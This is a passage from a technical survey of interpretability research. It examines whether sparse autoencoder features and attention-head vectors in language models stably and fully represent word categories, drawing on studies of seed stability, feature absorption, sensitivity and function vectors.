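This rule produced the 30% overlap mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose trained those two SAEs, with 131,000 features each, on a feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Two SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. They conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes the activations but does not provide a universal list of the model's features.

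Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each feature returns. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared each feature in one SAE with the features in the other 95:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95.

A feature counted as a match if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of feature i. The average p̂ was about 0.75, but most features had values near 0 or 1. Roughly half were stable (found in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and 8–10% were unstable (found in at most 5%).

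### Why one study found 30% and the other 75%

The average p̂ is also the expected share of one SAE's features that appear in another, so the two percentages measure the same kind of thing. The matching rules differ in two ways. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several features to match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave them almost the same matches. They also compared only the decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well.

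A stricter matching rule can greatly reduce the share of features counted as the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. In one SAE design, at 50 million tokens, 83% of features had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder, but only 29% also reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both. At 5 million tokens, the figures were 67% and 2%.

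The looser figure can be misleading. In one pair where the encoder and decoder agreed, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference SAEs, so two SAEs can have similar reconstruction quality without having the same features.

The models and dictionary sizes also differ. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and their Llama dictionary was eight times the size of the GPT-2 one. But when Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the size of the GPT-2 dictionary, the stable share fell only from 45% to 43%. The same change at layer 7 of Pythia-160M raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%. The effect of size therefore depends on the model, and we can't tell from these studies how much of the gap between 30% and 75% each difference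 explains.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Both main results come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried the older design, which penalizes the sum of the feature strengths. With about as many features active at a time, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. SAEs with a learned threshold for each feature, the type used in the Gemma 3 270M study, fell in between, with about 60% stable and 3–5% unstable.

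Stability alone therefore does not show that a feature belongs to the model. If several dictionaries describe the activations equally well, a training rule that always selects the same one will give stable features even though the choice is arbitrary. With longer training, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% rather than falling to zero, even with 10 billion training tokens.

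### Features that fail to return

Unstable features in GPT-2 tend to respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a label for each feature and kept the labels that predicted the feature's activity well. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. One unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones responded to words about peace and calm or about storage containers. Given only the labels, GPT-5 distinguished stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

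The features for peace and storage containers represent word categories in the sense used here, so repeated training can find the same category feature. But some stable features respond to a single word, and Paulo and Belrose found features with clear meanings that had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. A feature can therefore have a clear label and still not reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

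An unstable feature could still carry information that the model needs. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues masked groups of features by setting their strengths to zero before the decoder added up the reconstruction. The average stable feature was active on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%, so to make the comparison fair, they compared N stable features with 4N unstable ones. The larger group is active more often in total (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44), but unstable features also tend to be weaker, so the two groups contribute roughly equal amounts of activity.

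The first measure was explained variance,

EV = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction after masking and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. For the second measure, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the masked reconstruction and let the model predict the next token. Masking the unstable features made both results only slightly worse, while masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

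This makes it less likely that unstable features are important parts of the model under arbitrary names. But both measures average over all kinds of text. A feature active on one token in 500 could be essential for a few words and still barely change the average. Gerasimov and colleagues also chose the features at random within each group, so the result does not show that every unstable feature for a word category is unimportant.

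A researcher with only one SAE can estimate which of its features would reappear if it were retrained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a classifier that uses six statistics from a single training run. It ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. How closely other features crowd around a feature is a strong predictor on its own. The classifier can help a researcher decide which features to check, but it does not replace retraining.

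### Different features for the same region

A feature may fail to return because the new SAE describes the same part of activation space in another way. Suppose two SAEs use the two pairs of directions that spanned the same plane earlier: (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first, and (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The average concrete word is at (1, 3) and the average abstract word at (0.4, 2.2). Each feature's strength is the dot product of the point with its direction:

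| | Concrete, at (1, 3) | Abstract, at (0.4, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE's features | 1 and 3 | 0.4 and 2.2 |
| Second SAE's features | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Score along (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 2 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the points exactly with two active features, so the two pairs of features have equal loss for a TopK SAE that keeps two. In the first SAE, both features are stronger for concrete words. In the second, only one feature differs between the categories. A researcher with only one of these SAEs might therefore report two concreteness features from the first or a single one from the second.

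The category direction is the concrete average minus the abstract average, or (0.6, 0.8). It is calculated from the points, so it is the same whichever SAE the researcher trains. In this example, it lines up with one of the second SAE's features by coincidence. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features would give a reason to prefer one pair of features if enough words lay exactly along its directions, but these two points are not enough to choose between the pairs.

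Under the 0.7 rule, the second SAE's first feature matches (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but its other feature has no match. In three dimensions, every feature can fail to match. For example, the directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis.

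Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this can happen during training. They created 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the SAEs found a similar plane each time.

GPT-2's unstable features also share a region. The main directions among the unstable features in one SAE accurately described those in the others. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

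But the region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features fill about 59–65% of the available dimensions (450 to 500 out of 768), while stable ones fill about 80%. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of any set of directions spread evenly through the space, so some overlap is inevitable. The classifier's success on new SAEs is better evidence of a shared region because it does not depend on the researcher's choice of subspace size. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Since so many of these features respond to spelling, the shared region does not show that concrete or abstract words have their own subspace.

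### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

A researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary, which can change the features it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Similarly, a feature for physical objects in a small dictionary could become separate features for minerals, tools and body parts in a larger one.

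Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked some of that feature's information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had similar information, which is now included twice.

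In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. Adding these features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete and not just coarser.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximates each of 49,152 directions by combining a few of its own 2,304. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others, so the pieces reflected both meaning and spelling.

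The sparsity penalty can produce such combined features, as it favoured the fused dictionary in the earlier example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small SAE can use six features and activate two for a blue square, while a larger one can have nine, one for each colour-shape pair, and activate only one. A bigger dictionary may therefore match the model's simpler properties less closely.

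The evidence against atomic features is only partial. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces are therefore informative, but a feature may also contain something they leave out. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models, using SAEs far smaller than the largest in use.

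Their results also show why reproducibility across seeds is not enough. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 found that different seeds shared over 90% of their features. A researcher could therefore find the same feature with every seed and still lose it by choosing a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. But whether the model itself contains a concreteness feature should not depend on the size of the dictionary.

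### Concepts with several valid dictionaries

Some concepts may have no single correct set of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts such as temperature, colour and age, whose values form a smooth curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of features that are active together and span the space around it, or it can tile the manifold with features that each cover only one part.

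Concreteness could be represented either way, since people rate words on a scale rather than simply as concrete or abstract. One SAE might have one feature for the most concrete words, such as "limestone", and another feature for moderately concrete words. A second SAE could divide the same scale at different points. Their individual features would then not match, even though both dictionaries described the scale equally well. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for instability across seeds.

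They prove that a small group of features will capture such a shape under certain conditions. For a shape that lies in a plane, two features must span the plane, and no two features in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity above 1/3 in absolute value. The proof also assumes an ideal method for choosing the active features, which a trained encoder only approximates. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in practice, SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, using many overlapping features that each cover part of the shape.

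Researchers can still recover groups of features from which ones tend to be active together and which ones tend not to be. The second pattern matters because two features that cover different parts of the same scale are rarely active on the same word. A researcher who looked only for features with similar directions could miss the connection between them.

If almost any set of unmatched features could be a different tiling of the same shape, instability would always count in favour of the category-level view. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to identify the shape in one SAE and then show that another SAE's features describe the same shape better than randomly chosen features do.

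### A deciding test for word categories

The existing results support each view for some features. Some features for groups of related words are stable, as the individual-feature view predicts. The unstable features show that a region can persist while its individual features change, as the category-level view predicts. Researchers would need to run the same tests on the features that favour concrete or abstract words.

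Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs that differ only in their seed, which makes part of this possible. The first Gemma Scope release would not have worked because, according to Paulo and Belrose, its SAEs all used the same seed, so similarities between them may partly reflect their shared starting point.

The researcher would first use half of the words to choose the features in each SAE that favour concrete words. They would then match these features across seeds and compare the share that reappears with the share for other features that are active equally often. Next, they would try to separate the remaining words using only the features that reappeared. If these worked as well as the full set of chosen features in SAEs of several sizes, the result would strongly support the individual-feature view.

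The category-level view instead predicts that few of the chosen features would return, but that those from one SAE would span nearly the same subspace as those from another. The overlap would have to be greater than for equally large sets of similarly active features unrelated to concreteness. A constant difference between the concrete and abstract averages would not be evidence for this view, because calculating it doesn't involve an SAE. If neither the features nor their subspace returned, the supposed category features would probably be products of the training run or of how the researcher selected them.

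Retraining alone cannot test the contextual view, because every SAE is trained on the same activations. A feature for concrete words could appear with all 96 seeds and still stop responding when "Limestone is" becomes "Describe limestone:". A researcher would therefore have to repeat the comparison in each prompt format.

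## Whether a category's features respond to every instance

A feature that appears with every training seed can still be inactive on many members of its category. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, which do not show the instances it misses. Studies that check for missed instances find them even in features with clear labels, and more often in larger dictionaries. This makes it doubtful that single features detect whole categories. However, the way researchers train SAEs is part of the cause, so a feature's failure to activate on a word does not mean that the language model fails to recognize the word.

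### Precision and recall

Suppose a researcher tests a feature labelled "minerals" on 1,000 words, of which 100 name minerals:

| | Mineral words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 3 |
| Feature inactive | 40 | 897 |

Precision (P) is the share of the words activating the feature that belong to the category, here 60/63, or 95%. Recall (R) is the share of the category's words that activate the feature, here 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.74. A feature detector needs both high precision and high recall.

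A researcher can't estimate recall from the strongest examples. The 20 words that activate this feature most may all be minerals, but they could be the same 20 if the feature were active on all 100 minerals. They also give only partial evidence of precision, because the three mistakes may be among the weaker activations.

Precision also depends on how common the category is in the test. In ordinary text with one mineral word in 1,000, the same feature would be correctly active 0.6 times per 1,000 words and wrongly active about 3.3 times. Its precision would fall from 95% to 15%, while its recall would stay at 60%. A short list with equal numbers of members and non-members can make a narrow feature look far more precise than it is in ordinary text.

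### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers found a related problem when labelling neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an older Google language model, sentences from four sources and read the ones that most activated each neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these sources could have confidently given the neuron a label that failed on the others.

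The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in activation space. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

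Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to where the sentences lie in activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to share some property, but that property changes with the source. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

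Some directions did keep a meaning across all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by neuron activation. For about 1.6% of the pairings of a neuron with a common token, the token became steadily more frequent in all four sources as activation rose, or steadily rarer in all four. The probability of a steady trend arising by chance in one source is 2/5!, or 1.7%, so the same trend in all four would be extremely rare by chance.

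SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they are inactive on most inputs, but their labels often rest on the same kind of evidence. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces the risk by using a neuron's top examples from at least two collections of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could remain if those examples all came from one kind of text.

### Testing a feature on new examples

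Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for texts that a feature should respond to but doesn't, without using feature labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. If the examples mentioned watermelons, so did the new texts. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Leaving out labels avoids an ambiguity, since a feature labelled "fruit" may be inactive on "pear" only because the label is too broad.

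In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the features were active. They also found it in seven SAE designs at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs like those in the Gemma 3 270M study.

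Some features fall well below these averages. Of the features tested in one SAE with a million features, 1,347 had high interpretability scores, but 82 of these were active on at most half of their new texts. Ten texts give only a rough estimate for one feature, but if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9, chance would produce only about two scores this low.

Failure to activate on a new text counts against a feature only if the text resembles the feature's examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 102 texts with features' examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. At least one annotator was also an author, but hiding each text's source reduces the risk of bias.

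The study excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often became inactive when Tian and colleagues shortened the examples. These filters removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The results therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, while the contextual view is mainly about features that need more context.

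High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall for a category. A feature active only on "limestone" could have a sensitivity of 1, because the new texts would mention limestone too, but it would miss every other mineral.

In TopK SAEs, rewording can also make a feature miss an instance because another feature outranks it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies features that are active on a text but inactive on a paraphrase with the same meaning. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only the two strongest features, and the three strongest candidates have strengths of 5, 3 and 2.9. If a paraphrase raises the third to 3.1, the second becomes inactive although its own strength has not changed. The paper uses the share of near ties at the cutoff as a warning sign.

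### General features with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that some misses follow a pattern they call absorption, in which a general feature can be inactive on words for which the SAE has a more specific feature. They studied words grouped by first letter, which is not a category of meaning but leaves no doubt about which words belong.

One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

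This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents both the word and its first letter than when two separate features do, just as it was lower with a single mammal feature in the earlier animal example. That dictionary might still contain a general animal feature, but it would be active only on animals such as "snake" that had no narrower feature.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from four known directions. The first was present in 25% of cases and each of the others in 5%. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first direction did not activate if the second was also present. That feature had perfect precision, but it missed 5 of every 25 cases in which the first direction was present, so its recall was 80%.

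Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the "short" feature carried the missing information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as strong, so its contribution along the probe's direction was similar. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the letter. When they removed the part along the probe's direction before ablating the feature, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore carried information about the letter that a researcher who looked only at the general feature would have missed.

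None of the Gemma 2 2B SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with few features active at a time tended to have letter features with high precision but low recall, while those with many active tended to have letter features with high recall but low precision. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

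The same could happen with categories of meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that is inactive on "Lily" because that name has its own feature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a ten-word example to show how to score such gaps. If the main feature is active on seven words and other features cover the remaining three, recall is 70% and absorption is 30%.

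*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a shared feature is cheaper than specific ones. Suppose k members of a category are present together, each with a part of length α that the shared direction doesn't describe, and each active feature costs λ. Using only the shared feature costs λ + kα², while using one feature per member costs kλ. These are equal when

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

If α is 0.5 and two members are present, the shared feature gives a lower loss when λ is above 0.5. If only one is present, as when an activation represents a single word, the shared feature never gives a lower loss, however high the penalty. This fits the case of "short", although *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the opposite outcome, where the dictionary keeps the shared direction and loses the specific features.

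CharlesL's test for robust features could not detect such gaps, because a feature active only on "blood" could pass it. Listing the words that activated each feature would reveal the gaps.

### From one dataset to another

A feature may also work well on one kind of text and fail on another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, which is whether a model has enough information to answer a question. Answerability is a property of questions, so the study applies to word categories only by analogy.

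Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, to choose SAE features and train probes for a Gemma 2 model. At layer 31, the best single features were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for the probes. The probes had an advantage because training could adjust their weights to fit SQuAD, while a single feature's direction was already fixed and only its scale and cutoff could be adjusted.

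The probes did not consistently outperform the features on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations, which were unanswerable if a variable had no value. A few features matched the probe on another set of questions about short passages. Some also did well on questions about the ages of actors and invented people, where the probe did badly. The features chosen on SQuAD performed poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

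By contrast, rewording the SQuAD instructions in five ways made little difference to the features or the probe, so testing only changes of wording would have missed the failures on other datasets.

Heindrich and colleagues found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each dataset when they searched on that dataset. At layer 20, the good features for three of the datasets were not the ones they had found using SQuAD. They conclude that the usual search can miss features that generalize. The model may also have no single concept of answerability, since recognizing an actor's name is quite different from noticing an undefined variable. Because of the probe's failures, the study isn't evidence for a category direction over individual features.

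### One topic in different written forms

A series of exploratory posts on LessWrong asked whether features follow a text's topic or its written form. The first, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, searched GPT-2 Small for "specialist" features using 70 texts in seven categories, including mathematics and Python code. A feature's score for a category was the number of texts in that category that activated it above a threshold, minus the number of other texts that did. The mathematics specialist responded mainly to symbols such as + and =, and the Python specialist to code punctuation. The author reports observing this pattern but not proving it systematically.

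*A black box made less opaque part 2* tests this more directly on GPT-2 Small, using 241 sets of matched texts that the author wrote with the help of a language model. One set consists of "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* extends the test to Gemma 2 9B. The specialist features for different forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialists. The author concluded that specialist features mainly detect syntax, meaning the written form.

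As in the Gemma 3 270M study, the Jaccard scores make the overlap look smaller than it is. If each form has five specialists, as in the author's worked example, the averages correspond to between one and two shared features out of five. Random sets of five from GPT-2's dictionary of 24,576 features would almost never share any. The scoring did not force the overlap to be low, because it did not count other forms of the same topic as texts outside the category.

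Some of the topics are defined by their form. Rewriting "omg thats so funny" as "That's very funny" removes much of what made it resemble a social-media post, so we would expect the features to change. The non-English texts are in Spanish, French and German, and the different features active on them could simply detect different languages. The results also do not extend to all SAE features, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature and many of Brinkmann and colleagues' grammatical features were shared across languages.

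When the author compared the strengths of all features, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the same topic in different forms and 0.14 for different topics. For Gemma, the post gives two pairs of same-topic and different-topic figures, 0.825 and 0.695 in one pair and 0.93 and 0.80 in the other, with a gap of 0.13 in both. In Gemma, texts grouped by topic only in the final layer.

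This resembles CharlesL's conclusion that a contrast can persist while the most selective features change. But some matched texts, such as "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today", share most of their words, so the similarity between forms may partly reflect vocabulary rather than meaning.

### Whether a set of features can cover a category

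Several features together may cover a category that no single feature covers. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with uppercase "L". A probe that used both identified the letter much better than a probe that used only one. This is a case of feature splitting, and it does little harm because both features are easy to find. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that groups of features in image models also matched attributes of birds better than single features did.

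Larger sets of features can improve recall but reduce precision. If ten features are each wrongly active on 1% of words outside the category, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will be wrongly active on about 10% of those words (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A set can also achieve high recall by having a separate feature for each member. Fifty features for 50 minerals would cover all 50 but might miss a mineral not among them. Heindrich and colleagues found that adding features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other datasets groups of features did no better than the best single feature.

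A researcher who relies on a set of features accepts that no single feature detects the category, and must then explain why these features belong together. The set does not show that the model has the category if only the researcher's word list connects them. But if the features share a component along one direction, as the S feature and the "short" feature did, that direction connects them, as the category-level view holds.

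A weaker version of the individual-feature view could still be true, in which a small set of features chosen on some members of a category also covers new members in new texts. CharlesL's 33 most consistent concrete features have not yet been tested in this way.

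## Whether the structure that survives a change of format drives behaviour

A representation can stay the same across formats and still have little effect on the model's answer. Researchers found signs of this in tasks such as giving a word's opposite, where the parts of the model that represented the task most consistently across formats were mostly not the parts that most affected the answer. For word categories, some evidence suggests that the shared representation does affect the answer, since one model used much the same internal query to find the fruit in lists with different layouts and languages. Ablating a single feature often can't show whether it normally affects the answer, because other parts of the model may compensate.

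### Two ways to choose attention heads

Each layer of a model has many attention heads. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one and adds its own vector to the residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a small set of heads, ten in the model GPT-J, that have a strong effect when a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector. Adding it to the activations for a different prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

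Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether function vectors stay the same when the prompt format changes. They used seven relations between words: opposites, synonyms, translation, cause and effect, past tense, plurals, and the category a word belongs to ("apple → fruit"). Each relation appeared in open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, and tested four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5.

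They chose heads in two ways. The first was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A clean prompt might contain "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and a corrupted one "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where the examples no longer show a relation. The effect of a head a is

effect(a) = P(y | corrupted prompt, with a set to ā) − P(y | corrupted prompt),

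where y is the right answer and ā is the head's average output on clean prompts. If "dirty" has a probability of 5% after the corrupted prompt and 25% once ā is in place, the effect is 0.20. Opiełka and colleagues averaged this over prompts, relations and formats, and built function vectors from the heads with the highest averages.

The second method, representational similarity analysis, ignores the model's answer. It takes the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checks whether pairs with the same relation are the most similar:

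score(a) = ρ(similarity of each pair, 1 if the pair shares a relation and 0 if not),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. With only four prompts there are six pairs, and two imaginary heads might give these similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open / opposites, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Category, open / category, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
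| Opposites, open / category, open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Opposites, multiple-choice / category, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Opposites, open / category, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Opposites, multiple-choice / category, open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible value given the ties in the second column. Head B responds mainly to the format and scores 0. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector.

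### One relation in different formats

The two methods' top-ten lists had one head in common in Llama 3.1 8B and none in the other three models. However, Llama has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share only 0.1 of a head on average. The small overlap shows that the heads with the largest effects are not especially consistent across formats, but it doesn't show that the two properties exclude each other. Llama's two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten by chance.

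Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, while function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B grouped by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format. For the same relation, the function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles to each other.

A change of language matters less than a change from open questions to multiple choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, found that function vectors for open questions in different languages still grouped by relation, while the multiple-choice vectors formed their own group. The later study found the same separation when the model had to write out the chosen word, so the use of letters as answers does not alone explain it.

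Opiełka and colleagues also looked at three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that were among the ten most effective in every format. The heads' outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice questions, but the outputs for a relation in open questions were again nearly at right angles to those for the same relation in multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues infer that these heads have no linear representation of the relation that is independent of format.

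That inference is too strong, because a large difference between formats can hide a shared direction. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector encode the format and the third encodes the relation. The vectors for opposites are (4, 0, 1) in open questions and (0, 4, 1) in multiple-choice questions, and those for the category task are (4, 0, −1) and (0, 4, −1). The cosine similarity is 1/17, or 0.06, between the two vectors for opposites and 15/17, or 0.88, between the two vectors for open questions. These values resemble the reported pattern, yet the third coordinate separates the relations perfectly in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the vectors would reveal the shared direction.

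### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

To see what the vectors do to the output, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with two competing tasks. One prompt gave examples of opposites and of translation into French, then ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added a multiple of a vector for opposites to the activation at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

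| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French fragments are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and a preference for French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly carried the format, in which every answer starts with a bracket. The concept vectors promoted the English opposite each time.

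This example is favourable because Opiełka and colleagues tuned the strength of steering and the number of heads on prompts about opposites. Across all the relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent ones. Some of that consistency could be due to the smaller effects. One of the study's measures is how much the model's predictions differ after steering with vectors from different formats, so a vector that did nothing would get a perfect score.

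A test in Spanish is harder to explain that way. Given a Spanish prompt, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite, for example from "vivo" (alive) towards "muerto" (dead). The vector seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to give an opposite, while the prompt determined the language.

A vector can improve accuracy without encoding the intended task, so it is important to see which words gain probability. In a separate 2026 experiment, vectors for moving a given number of months forward raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 8% to 26%. But when the experimenters extracted the vectors from examples covering only four months of the year, up to 95% of the outputs were a month next to the one in the question, regardless of the intended shift. This was not visible in the average accuracy, partly because an adjacent month is the right answer for shifts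 of one or eleven.

### Detectors or a backup

Concept vectors work only if the prompt already contains the concept. In Opiełka and colleagues' earlier study, function vectors produced the right answer to prompts without examples 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors did so 14% and 2% of the time. The study also found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong.

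Activation patching may be an unfair test of the concept heads for the same reason. A corrupted prompt no longer shows the relation, so patching a head can succeed only if it restores the task from scratch. Patching a head that only strengthens a task already in the prompt would have little effect.

Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also copied outputs between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. One to four of the five most effective heads were again function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. When the receiving prompt was multiple-choice, the largest average effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so those cases provide little evidence. With open questions, the largest effects ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, including 0.23 for copying multiple-choice outputs into English open questions. The function-vector heads must therefore carry something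 useful in both formats, even though their outputs look so different.

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations. The concept heads may detect the relation and the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept heads may belong to a backup mechanism that normally has little influence. Ablating the concept heads together could help decide between these explanations. If the function-vector heads depend on the concept heads, performance should fall. If the concept heads are only a backup, performance should fall much more when the function-vector heads are ablated too.

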